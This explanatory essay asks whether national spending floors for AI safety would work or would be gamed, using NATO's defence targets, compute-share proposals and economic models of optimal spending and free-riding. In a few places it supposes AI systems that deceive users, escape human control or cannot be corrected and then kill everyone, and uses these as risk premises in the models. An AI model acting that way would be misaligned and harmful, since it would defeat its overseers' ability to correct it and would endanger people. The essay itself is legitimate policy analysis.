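# National spending floors for AI safety and resilience: would they work or invite gaming?

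## What a spending floor is, and how NATO came to have one

A spending floor requires at least a fixed share of a country's income, budget or some other total to go to a stated purpose. Some governments bind themselves this way for schools and health care. The best-known example is in defence. Since 2006, the members of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, have had a guideline that each should spend at least 2% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) on defence, and in 2025 they agreed on 5%. Some economists and AI researchers now want a floor for artificial intelligence, which would commit a fixed share of national income to research that makes AI systems safer and to preparations for the harm those systems might do.

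The worry about a spending floor is that a finance ministry can meet it by relabelling existing spending instead of spending more. No AI floor has a record that would settle which option governments would choose, so the evidence has to come from other floors, and NATO's is the obvious one to examine. Its members have had a numerical target for twenty years, under very different budgets and with very different neighbours. Their spending is also easier to compare, because NATO (2026) publishes members' defence figures back to 1949 and has used a common definition of defence expenditure since 1963. And defence, like AI safety, is partly a shared good, since each member gains from what the others spend.

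### Floors, ceilings and targets

A spending floor sets a minimum, which gives the officials who report spending a reason to count doubtful items, whereas a budget ceiling gives them a reason to leave those items out. A floor also applies every year, unlike a one-off pledge. In NATO's *Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), for example, the allies pledged €70 billion in military equipment, assistance and training for Ukraine for that year. Because the floor is a share of GDP, the required sum grows with the economy, but a country can also reach the floor because its economy shrinks. If a country spends 1.8% of GDP on defence and its output then falls by a tenth, the same spending becomes 2% of GDP.

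Floors and one-off pledges are both input targets, which set how much money or other resources go in. A capability target sets what a country must be able to do, such as field a brigade in 30 days or restore power within a set time. NATO uses both kinds. Alongside the spending guideline, its planners assign each ally military tasks under the alliance's defence plans, including air defence, combat brigades, transport and long-range fire. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In Conversation with Amb. Doug Lute and Col. Jordan Becker* (2024), Doug Lute, the US ambassador to NATO from 2013 to 2017, called these assignments the most important measure of output and regretted that the public hears almost nothing about progress on them. NATO has a decent reason for keeping quiet, since a list of unmet targets would reveal its weak points. As a result, though, public debate focuses on percentages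 of GDP, which anyone can look up.

Additionality is the part of reported spending that would not have happened without the rule. Suppose a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion must report 1.5% of it, or €15 billion, as resilience spending. Its ministries had already planned €14 billion of bridge repairs, port works and network security. Officials count these as resilience spending, and the parliament votes for another €1 billion. The country reports €15 billion and meets its target, but the additionality is €1 billion. The rest is reclassification, or relabelling, which means counting towards a target money that was already there or that serves another purpose. In real budgets the split is much harder to see, because nobody can know what budget the parliament would have passed without the rule.

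### From money to protection

Even new money protects people only indirectly. It buys goods and staff, which together make up a capability, and that capability may then protect people. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute interview, Jordan Becker, a US Army colonel who teaches international relations at West Point, described a line from inputs through "intermediate outputs" (tanks, planes, trucks) to final outputs such as peace and intact borders. He said measurement gets harder at every step.

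The first link can break because some defence spending adds nothing to a country's present strength. NATO's definition of defence expenditure includes pensions for retired soldiers and civilian staff, and research on weapons that never reach production. These are legitimate costs of having an army, but a country can raise its percentage by spending more on them. The next link can break because a tank battalion isn't a usable capability without trained crews, fuel, ammunition and the means to move. The last link depends on what other countries do, so a well-armed country may still be attacked, and a badly armed one may have decades of peace because no neighbour wants to fight it.

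Becker is less worried about the early links than this might suggest. He expected a sizeable gap between what allies spent and the equipment they ended up with, but found a remarkably tight correlation, which he sums up as "you get what you pay for". That is a serious point in favour of input targets. But he says the finding covers only things that can be counted, which leaves out most of what turns equipment into security.

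### From "aim to move towards" to 5%

NATO's defence ministers agreed on the 2% guideline in 2006, but most members ignored it for years. In 2013 only four allies met it, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Wales Summit*. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that September the alliance's heads of state and government took up the guideline themselves at a summit in Wales.

NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014) made a mild commitment. Allies already spending 2% of GDP on defence would "aim to continue" doing so. Those below it would halt any decline in spending, aim to raise it in real terms as GDP grew, and "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". Members would also aim to spend at least 20% of their defence budgets on major new equipment, including related research and development. Without this second input target, a country could meet the 2% guideline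 through salaries and pensions while its equipment aged. The leaders also agreed to output measures, though few people remember them. All forces should meet NATO guidelines for deployability, sustainability and "other agreed output metrics", and the allies would review national progress every year.

The pledge was hedged because all 28 leaders had to agree to it. Lute recalled that the German ambassador inserted "move towards" at the last minute so that Germany could join the consensus. He pointed out that, read strictly, the wording would have let a large ally keep the pledge by spending one euro more in the tenth year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and NATO's secretary general had reportedly wanted shorter-term, binding commitments. Lute defends the input target as what 28 governments could be persuaded to sign in 2014.

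For most of the decade after 2014, sceptics of the pledge seemed right. A 2023 opinion piece in The Japan Times mocked its "slippery" wording and counted seven allies above 2% in the previous year, up from three in 2014. A year later, the count was 23 of 32. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the jump alone is weak evidence that the pledge worked. It does show that the soft wording did not stop most members from reaching 2%.

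At Vilnius in 2023, NATO leaders made an "enduring commitment" to spend at least 2% of GDP a year, the first of these texts that reads like a floor. Two years later, in The Hague, they raised the commitment to 5% by 2035. Piotr Szymański, in *NATO summit in The Hague*, attributes the number to demands from US President Donald Trump and describes a meeting designed to avoid contentious matters, with a declaration of only five points, a record low.

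In that declaration, which NATO (2025) published on 25 June, allies "will allocate at least 3.5% of GDP annually" to core defence, under the agreed definition of defence expenditure. They also "will account for up to 1.5%" for a wider set of purposes, including protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation and the defence industry. Only the core commitment is worded as a floor. "Up to" sets a ceiling, and "account for" is a bookkeeping term. In practice, though, NATO treats the 1.5% as a level to reach, and a member that wants to reach 5% without spending more than 3.5% on core defence has to use all of it.

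The allies also define core defence spending more tightly than resilience spending. Core defence payments must come from the national government and serve the needs of its own armed forces, those of other allies or the alliance as a whole. Police and coast guards count only in proportion to the units that have military training and equipment, can operate under military authority and could realistically deploy abroad. Civil defence does not count. For resilience, the declaration gives an open-ended list that begins "inter alia" ("among other things"). The promise of annual plans showing "a credible, incremental path" likewise covers only the 3.5%. In 2029 the allies will review the trajectory and balance of the whole scheme.

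Core spending has risen. European allies and Canada went from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025, and their spending grew by nearly 20% in real terms in 2025 alone. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), five allies are expected to meet the 3.5% guideline in 2026 and 17 the 1.5% guideline, nine years before the deadline. The smaller target is easier to reach, but a category that more than half the members can fill within about a year of its creation probably includes a good deal that they were already buying. How much depends on what each of them has counted.

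### A rule without a penalty

NATO cannot fine or suspend a member for missing the target. The Czech defence economist Vojtěch Müllner (2026) writes in *Beyond "5% of GDP"* that NATO's commitments do not work as legally enforceable fiscal rules and that no direct mechanism compels members to meet them. By a strict definition, then, NATO's floor is a guideline. Cook and Fraser (2026), in *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets*, report that when journalists asked Secretary General Mark Rutte in July 2026 what would happen to members without a clear plan, he said of convincing them that "we have ways to do that" and did not elaborate. The Ankara declaration two days later described the allies as "delivering on" the commitment and set no sanction.

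Allies that fall short face publicity and American displeasure instead. NATO publishes each member's percentage every year, and Becker thinks this quiet shaming works better than harsh words from Washington, because the members themselves agreed to the standard. American pressure isn't only about spending. Spain endorsed the 5% goal in The Hague while insisting it could do its share for less, and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez put the figure at 2.1%. At the Ankara summit Trump called for an end to all trade with Spain, but ABC News' *Trump calls for US to cut off trade with Spain* (2026) shows that he was also angry about Spain's position on the war with Iran. Similarly, the depth of the coming US troop cuts in Europe depends on how far allies take over the continent's conventional defence, but Cook (2026), in *US defense review presses NATO allies*, found that the questionnaire for the Pentagon's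 review of its forces there also asks whether allies will give US forces free use of their bases and airspace. Spending more is therefore one of several ways a government can stay out of trouble with Washington.

Because governments face so little compulsion, much depends on whether they wanted the target. Müllner scored 25 members on their public stance between May and November 2025, from 0 for outright resistance to 1 for driving the pledge. The average was 0.57. Fifteen countries counted as supporters, but only seven of them as strong supporters. The United States was in a category of its own as the pledge's instigator. Belgium, Canada, Italy and Slovakia accepted the pledge and then softened it with delays, fiscal caveats or flexible accounting, and Spain scored zero. The scores are rough because they rest on about three public sources per country, and public support doesn't guarantee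 spending. Britain was among the strongest supporters, but its defence secretary, John Healey, resigned in June 2026, saying the government was unwilling to spend.

### What a floor for AI would cover

Advocates of an AI floor have two different purposes in mind. One is AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, such as tests for whether a model will deceive its users or methods for predicting what it is about to do from its internal workings. Capability research makes AI systems more capable. (The term has nothing to do with NATO's capability targets.) The two overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could in good faith record the project as either.

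The other purpose is societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks, including harm done with or by AI. That covers hospitals that can keep running during a cyberattack, spare transformers for the power grid, and laboratories that can detect an engineered disease early.

AI safety research can benefit every country, whoever pays for it. Once a Canadian grant has paid for a better safety test and the researchers have published it, a laboratory in California or Shanghai can use it at almost no extra cost. Each government therefore has a reason to let another one pay. A safety method also protects no one until the companies that build the most powerful systems adopt it, and most governments that might fund the work have no such company at home. Resilience spending, by contrast, mostly benefits the country that pays for it. A backup generator in a Tallinn hospital keeps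 the lights on there. There are exceptions, since a country that catches an outbreak early protects its neighbours too. But a country usually has its own reasons to pay for resilience, so some of what it reported under a floor would be things it meant to buy anyway.

NATO's resilience guideline already covers critical infrastructure, networks and civil preparedness, so a member government with a separate AI floor could count the same spending on hardening its power grid toward both.

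## The shares proposed for AI and the models behind them

NATO's main targets are shares of GDP. Proposals for AI use shares of different totals: a research budget, a stock of computing power, or a country's whole income. This makes them hard to compare and changes who would have to comply.

### Who has asked for what

In the best-known proposal, made in 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published their paper, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, in 2024. The proposal is not binding, and it covers more than AI safety research. "Ethical use" includes work on privacy or discrimination that many companies already pay for, so a company could get some way towards a third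 by counting it.

Other proposals set a share of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, volunteered 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 for work on controlling very capable systems. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its forecasts of AI progress, proposes a compulsory version. The US government would require the leading companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough that the group could tolerate all of it going to capability research disguised as safety work. The government would raise the share only once the rule seemed to be producing safety work.

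The companies would also have to publish the results and most of the code from whatever they ran on their safety compute. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and doubts that regulators, who know less than the companies, could separate the two. Publication is meant to remove the reason to cheat, because a company that used its safety compute to improve its own models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may keep their best code out of work they have to publish, which would make the safety research less useful.

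In November, two of the group's writers, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a cap on capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* calls for companies to disclose how they use their compute and to shift it away from capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI speeds up AI research enough to set off an explosion in capabilities. In their worked example, which uses a milder limit, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%, while safety research rises from 4% to 11%.

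Like a budget ceiling, the cap would give companies a reason to leave borderline items out of the count. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen therefore count any work that improves capability at all as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give.

The exact numbers have little support. The AI Futures Project offers its 70% and 25% as examples. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, chose 25% because it is the midpoint of the 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs that safety often takes. The commitment would start when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also favours a trigger. If automated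 AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies would face incentives to move resources into wider use of AI, safety research or societal resilience.

None of this is law, and no bill or national strategy of 2026 is publicly known to set a binding minimum share for AI safety. Press accounts may miss a clause in a long bill, but they describe other kinds of measures. In September, US Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The closest measure to a minimum share is a California bill that would limit how much of their compute the five fastest-moving labs devote to recursive self-improvement,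 the use of AI to build better AI (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). A state office would adjust the limits every quarter. This is another ceiling, and a lab could comply without doing any more safety research.

### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that sum over twenty years gives $5,000 a year per person, somewhat more than 5% of GDP. The calculation counts only people now alive. Jones also points to a precedent: during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly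 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk entirely. How much a country should really spend depends on how far the risk falls for each dollar, and for that Jones needs a model. In it, a typical person divides income between consumption and spending to reduce the risk. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, the catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. The person should go on spending until another dollar would bring as much benefit as consumption as it would by improving the odds of survival. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three things:

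s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product of η, δ and v is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would be worthwhile.

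That figure takes η as given, although it should change with the amount a country spends. Jones therefore assumes a curve:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending (1%), φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove (half), and X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness parameter ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, which Jones sets at half. With these values, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This eliminates two thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

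Jones then changes his assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Money less effective, ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Money more effective, ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
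| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best share is lower at both ends of the effectiveness range. If money works very well, a country needs less of it, and if it works badly, the last few billions buy too little. At the low end, the best share also falls quickly to zero. Jones's rule of thumb is to spend nothing if ξ × T × W is below 1, where T is the number of years and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, here 0.6 of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the right budget would be zero. Solving his equation exactly, with the other baseline values unchanged, puts the cut-off at a ξ of about 15%, so the recommendation drops from 7% of GDP to nothing as ξ goes from 20% to 15%. Nobody has measured ξ for AI safety or anything close to it, so a government has no evidence to tell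 which of those values applies.

To account for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges, including ξ from 0 to 0.99 and the starting risk from 0 to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, which is the basis for his summary that most scenarios justify spending 1% or more. It was zero in another 33% of the runs and between zero and 1% in fewer than 2%. A legal minimum of 1% would therefore be wasteful in a third of the simulated worlds and far too low in most of the others. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65% isn't a probability that the money would be well spent.

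### The discussant's doubts

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper "admirably bold" in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* and defended working on important problems without good data. He questioned the effectiveness step, however, and compared Jones's two routes to an answer. The cautious value of η gives about $1,000 a person, a step he marked with question marks, while the curve gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Most of the gap comes from effectiveness. At the baseline optimum, 1% more spending cuts the risk by about 0.28%, nearly thirty times the cautious figure. The 15.8% share is therefore based on a much more optimistic view of what spending can do than the 1.8% share.

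Lashkari also asked what the money would buy. AI's danger is more speculative than the pandemic's visible deaths, and the investment is harder to describe than the well-defined cost of staying at home. He compared AI with climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters, and on which the United States spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP for mitigation and prevention. All US investment in AI came to about 1% of GDP when he spoke, so a safety floor at Jones's lower figure would have been about as large.

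Lashkari's objection about choices matters most for a floor. Jones treats safety spending as something society can increase separately while AI development continues. Lashkari pointed out that most of the measures in the paper by Bengio and his colleagues also affect how companies develop AI. Safety and capability work therefore overlap in many of the measures that a floor might fund. Lashkari's other points could raise the sum, since Jones leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power in a few hands.

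### What a planner would pay for certainty

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach even higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* by asking a different question. "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for everyone in a world where AI does all economically valuable work better than people. The planner can accept the risk of doom or give up a fraction of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate it.

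The calculations use odds at the low end of what AI experts have suggested, with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over the main decisions and a further 1% chance that people cannot correct it and it kills everyone fifty years later. Even at these odds, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year. The smallest share calculated is 12%. The share is 25% with a discount rate of 3% and an economy that grows by 30% a year thanks to AI, and it exceeds 90% with very patient planners.

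The model assumes that the planner's utility is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner regard this as conservative, because with the stronger risk aversion they find realistic, the planner would either refuse to build such AI or pay almost everything. The model also needs a value for being alive, which under logarithmic utility depends on how far today's consumption is above the minimum needed for survival. Their published numbers imply that it is about 47,000 times the minimum. If it were 100 times the minimum, the same formula would cut the smallest payment from 12% to about 6%. That is still a large payment, so this assumption affects how much the planner would pay more than whether it would pay.

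The main limitation of Growiec and Prettner's estimate as a guide to a spending floor is that it assumes the payment removes both risks completely, whereas Jones's model allows spending to be more or less effective. Growiec and Prettner estimate what safety would be worth if it could be bought. They call humanity's underinvestment "colossal" after comparing that value with current spending, which they put at close to zero percent of world GDP. The comparison is a good reason to look for ways to spend more, but it cannot show how much money today's researchers and institutions could turn into safety.

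### Who gives up the compute

A company that must use more compute for safety has to take it from something else, at least until it can buy more chips. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The lab in his model begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it needs 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans lose control along the way. Gan took these risk figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example and treats them as judgements because they can't be estimated from data. He repeats the main calculations with a 25% chance.

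Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later moment, so earlier work protects more. Adding compute brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that, at the starting allocation, half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows only with the square root of the compute it gets. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth.

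A regulator then limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case the limit is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the increase for safety comes entirely from customers, at a constant rate, safety's share can rise to just under 15% while the customers' share falls to 35% and capability research stays at half. If the lab also does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case.

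The other source is capability research. Taking compute from there slows the lab down and gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. In the baseline, a unit of compute from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit from customers. But the delay also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab can give them once its capability research is finished. Gan finds that the better source depends on how much compute customers could use at the end of that research. If they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's total, it is better to take the extra safety compute from customers. If they could use less, the delay does them little harm, and some of the compute should come from capability research as well.

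This threshold is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the service budget is three times as large, capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety, however much customers can use. The same happens if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Gan reports that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside service to paying customers. On those figures, the compute for safety should come from research. A floor that sets only the safety share would leave that decision to the company, which might prefer to ration its customers. The AI Futures Project's pair of minimums would remove that choice, because a lab that must give 70% of its compute to customers can meet the safety minimum only by cutting capability research.

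### From a large sum to a mandated share

None of these models includes the step at which a finance ministry or a company accountant decides what counts as safety spending. In Jones's curve, money that a country spends on safety reduces the risk. Growiec and Prettner's planner buys certainty. Gan explicitly assumes that the regulator can observe how the lab uses its compute and enforce the allocation, and that the lab "has no private objective". He does consider safety work that also advances capability, and finds that committing to a fixed share in advance is riskier in that case, though it loses little in his others.

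Jones's formula can be used to estimate how much relabelling would weaken a spending floor. Suppose a law requires spending 5% of GDP for ten years. With his baseline values, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.85% if all of the money is new and well spent. If four of the five percentage points are existing spending under a new name, the risk falls only to about 0.97%. The relabelled part costs taxpayers nothing extra and adds no protection, but the country's spending figure suggests that it has dealt with the problem. Jones's argument for spending more still applies, because most of the extra spending hasn't happened.

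It is worse if the money is new but goes to projects labelled as safety work that do little for safety. Taxpayers bear the full cost, and each dollar does less, as if ξ were lower. If only a fifth of the new money reached useful work, a ξ of 50% would fall to an effective 13%. That is below the 15% cut-off, so by Jones's reasoning the country would do better to spend nothing through that floor. A strict audit that catches old money could make this more likely if it pushes ministries to find new projects quickly and nobody checks what the projects achieve.

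Jones argues that AI companies' choices do huge harm to outsiders and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. This is a case for some compulsion, but he does not propose a mandate. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. A company would owe the same tax whatever it called its own research, so the tax would give it no reason to relabel capability work as safety. The public body that hands out the money would have to tell the two apart, and it has less to gain from a generous definition of safety.

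His 5% figure also depends on the assumption that everybody pays. The model uses one representative person for the whole population, so it leaves out each country's temptation to let others pay for the research.

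## What theory predicts: free-riding and relabelling

Free-riding means spending less on a shared good because others' spending already provides it. The standard economic account of it grew out of complaints about NATO. By the mid-1960s many Americans thought their country paid too much of the cost of the common defence, and some blamed irresponsible allies. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that costs would be shared just as unevenly if every government simply pursued its own interest.

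### Why the larger ally pays

Olson and Zeckhauser start with a country that has no allies. It buys defence until one more unit is worth no more to it than what it would have to give up. Once it joins an alliance, its allies' forces protect it too. Olson and Zeckhauser treat this protection as a public good, meaning that no one can exclude an ally from it, or that covering one more ally costs little or nothing. The free protection works like a gift of income. The country uses most of it for other things, so it spends less of its own money on defence. Its allies make the same calculation about its forces, and the alliance settles where no member would gain by changing its budget.

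Each government in an alliance stops buying defence when another unit would be worth no more to its own country than it costs, although that unit would also protect the other members. The alliance therefore has too little defence. The burden is also uneven, because the member that values defence most in absolute terms keeps buying after the rest have stopped. That is usually the richest member, but it could be a poorer one with an enemy on its border.

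A spending floor can be added to a numerical example with two allies, whose GDPs are €800 billion and €200 billion. Each values total protection at v × ln(Q), where Q is their combined spending in billions of euros and ln is the natural logarithm. Another billion is then worth about v/Q, which falls as Q rises. For each country, v is 1% of GDP in billions, which is 8 for the large country and 2 for the small one.

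Without an alliance, the large country would spend 8 billion, the level at which another billion is worth 8/8 = 1 to it, and the small country would spend 2 billion. If they kept these budgets as allies, they would have 10 billion between them, and another billion would be worth only 0.8 to the large country and 0.2 to the small one, so both cut. The large country stops cutting when the total reaches 8 billion. At that total, another billion is worth only 0.25 to the small country, so it spends nothing and gets four times the protection it would have bought alone. Another billion is worth 8/Q + 2/Q to the pair, where Q is their total spending. This equals its cost when Q is 10, so the allies spend 2 billion less than the joint optimum.

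The table shows what different floors would do. Net benefit is the value of the protection minus what the country pays.

| Rule | Large pays | Small pays | Total | Net benefit, large | Net benefit, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| 1% floor on the small country only | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.8% floor on both | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| 1% floor on both | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
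| 2% floor on both | 16 | 4 | 20 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

A floor on the small country alone provides no extra protection, because the large country cuts its own budget by the 2 billion that the small country adds. A floor on both countries raises total spending only once it passes 0.8% of GDP. Above that level, the floor stops the large country from cutting, so every further euro is additional. A 1% floor is optimal, but once the floor reaches about 1.23%, the two countries are together worse off than with no floor. The useful range in this example is therefore narrow, and a single percentage suits both countries only because the example assumes that they value protection in proportion to their incomes.

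The way the gains are divided also makes it harder to get every country to sign. The 1% floor makes the pair better off by only about 0.2, while the small country loses about 1.6 compared with free-riding. The large country would most like a floor on only the small country, because it could then cut its own spending. This matters for NATO, where the size of the coming American troop cuts depends on how much European allies take over. To the extent that Washington withdraws what Europe adds, the pledge shifts the burden without increasing protection.

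This exact offsetting holds well beyond the example. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews a result from the 1980s: if a government redistributes income among contributors to a public good, and all of them keep contributing, the total does not change. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) show that public provision raises the total only once it has driven voluntary giving to zero. In the example, a floor on the small country alone would raise the total above 8 only if it exceeded 4% of that country's GDP.

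A large country that saves 2 billion might spend part of it on protection, which the logarithmic formula ignores. But if it spent the usual 1% of this extra income that way, the total would rise only from 8 to 8.02. Olson and Zeckhauser found one exception, in times of extreme insecurity, when a country may put everything it gains into defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised beside it. A government that fears invasion doesn't free-ride much, but it also doesn't need a spending floor.

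Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that lecturing the small members was pointless, since low spending served their national interest just as high spending served America's. They proposed changing the incentives by having allies split the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as its benefits. If the two countries in the example split every billion 80 to 20, the large one would pay 0.8 of each billion and want a total of 8/0.8 = 10. The small one would pay 0.2 and want 2/0.2 = 10. They would pay 8 and 2, just as under the 1% floor, but neither would want to spend less. NATO already split the cost of its common pipelines and depots by fixed percentages, and smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income towards these than bigger ones did.

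### When the payer also gets something for itself

The theory fitted NATO's budgets in 1964 but later began to fit less well. The economist Todd Sandler and several colleagues explained this by looking at what defence spending buys. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) describes how the same budget yields several products. A nuclear submarine deters an attack on any ally, however many allies there are, so its protection is close to a pure public good. An army that guards one stretch of border has fewer troops for another. British troops in the Falklands or Greek troops on Cyprus protect interests that the rest of the alliance hardly shares. The more of the benefit a country can keep for itself, the more it will spend without pressure.

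Sandler and Murdoch therefore look at the share of the benefits of a country's defence spending that it can withhold from its allies. NATO's change of strategy in 1967 raised that share. Until then the alliance had relied on the threat of massive American nuclear retaliation. Under the new doctrine of flexible response, it planned to meet an attack first with forces suited to it, so a member that neglected its army risked being the one attacked.

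Pure free-riding seems to need unusual conditions. Economic historian Mark Harrison's Warwick lecture slides *The Cold War* (2019) draw on a study of seven pre-1945 alliance pairs. In five of them, defence mattered more than deterrence, and allies without access to each other's territory couldn't easily substitute for each other's forces. Germany, for example, could do little for Austria in the Balkans, so Austria had to defend itself there. Smaller and poorer members often carried the heavier burden.

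Suppose that, in the two-country example, half of the value comes from total spending and half from each country's own spending. The large country now values protection at 4 × ln(Q) + 4 × ln(its own spending), and the small one at ln(Q) + ln(its own spending). Without a floor, the large country spends about 7.5 and the small one 1.1, for a total of 8.6. The joint optimum is still 10, so a 1% floor on both adds 1.4 instead of 2. A floor on the small country alone now raises the total by about 0.5, because the small country spends 0.9 more and the large one cuts by less than 0.4. If all the benefits were private, each country would spend 1% of its GDP anyway and the floor would add nothing.

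Published AI safety research is near the shared end of this range, although a country that pays for it also gets some benefits of its own, such as experts its regulators can hire and a say in technical standards. The AI Futures Project proposes compulsory publication for companies, which would move their research further toward the shared end and weaken a company's own reason to do genuine safety work beyond the minimum. Among countries, the theory predicts that a few with the most at stake will pay for nearly everything. Faias and colleagues cite a finding that when there are very many possible contributors, only the richest one contributes.

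Offsetting cuts are a smaller worry for AI than for defence, at least at first. A country can cut only what it already spends, and Growiec and Prettner put the world's current spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of GDP. If Canada and a few European states adopted a floor tomorrow, the United States would have little to cut in response. Large cuts would become possible only once the big countries were spending substantial amounts.

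Most of the benefits of resilience stay in the country that pays for it, so a floor has less free-riding to correct. Governments may still spend too little on resilience, for instance because voters don't reward them for preventing disasters. A floor could help with that, but the argument for it would then be about shortsighted politics rather than free-riding. A government that is reluctant to spend on protecting its own country is also likely to look for ways around the rule.

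### How a ministry fills the gap

The analysis so far assumes that countries report only new spending on protection. But under the 1% floor, both countries in the first example would rather spend less. The small one would prefer to spend nothing, and the large one would prefer to spend 6 if the small one really spent 2. If they could relabel other spending at no cost, both would report 1% of GDP, while the large country's real spending would return to 8 and the small one's to 0. Relabelling thus lets countries keep free-riding under a floor.

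Relabelling usually has a political cost. The first few items are easy, because a grant for reliable software can pass as AI safety research without much argument, but later items are harder to defend to auditors, journalists and allies. In a simple model, a ministry has to fill the gap between its real spending and the floor with new money, relabelled money or both. Each billion of new money has a net political cost of 0.8, which is 1 for taking it from taxpayers or other programmes, minus 0.2 for the things it funds that voters like. Relabelling r billion has a political cost of (k/2) × r², so the marginal cost is k × r and rises with the amount relabelled. The number k measures how hard relabelling is, and it is higher with a precise definition and a good auditor and lower with a vague list of eligible purposes.

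The ministry relabels as long as that is cheaper than new money. It stops when k × r = 0.8, or r = 0.8/k, and fills the rest of the gap with new money. If the gap is smaller than 0.8/k, it fills the whole gap by relabelling.

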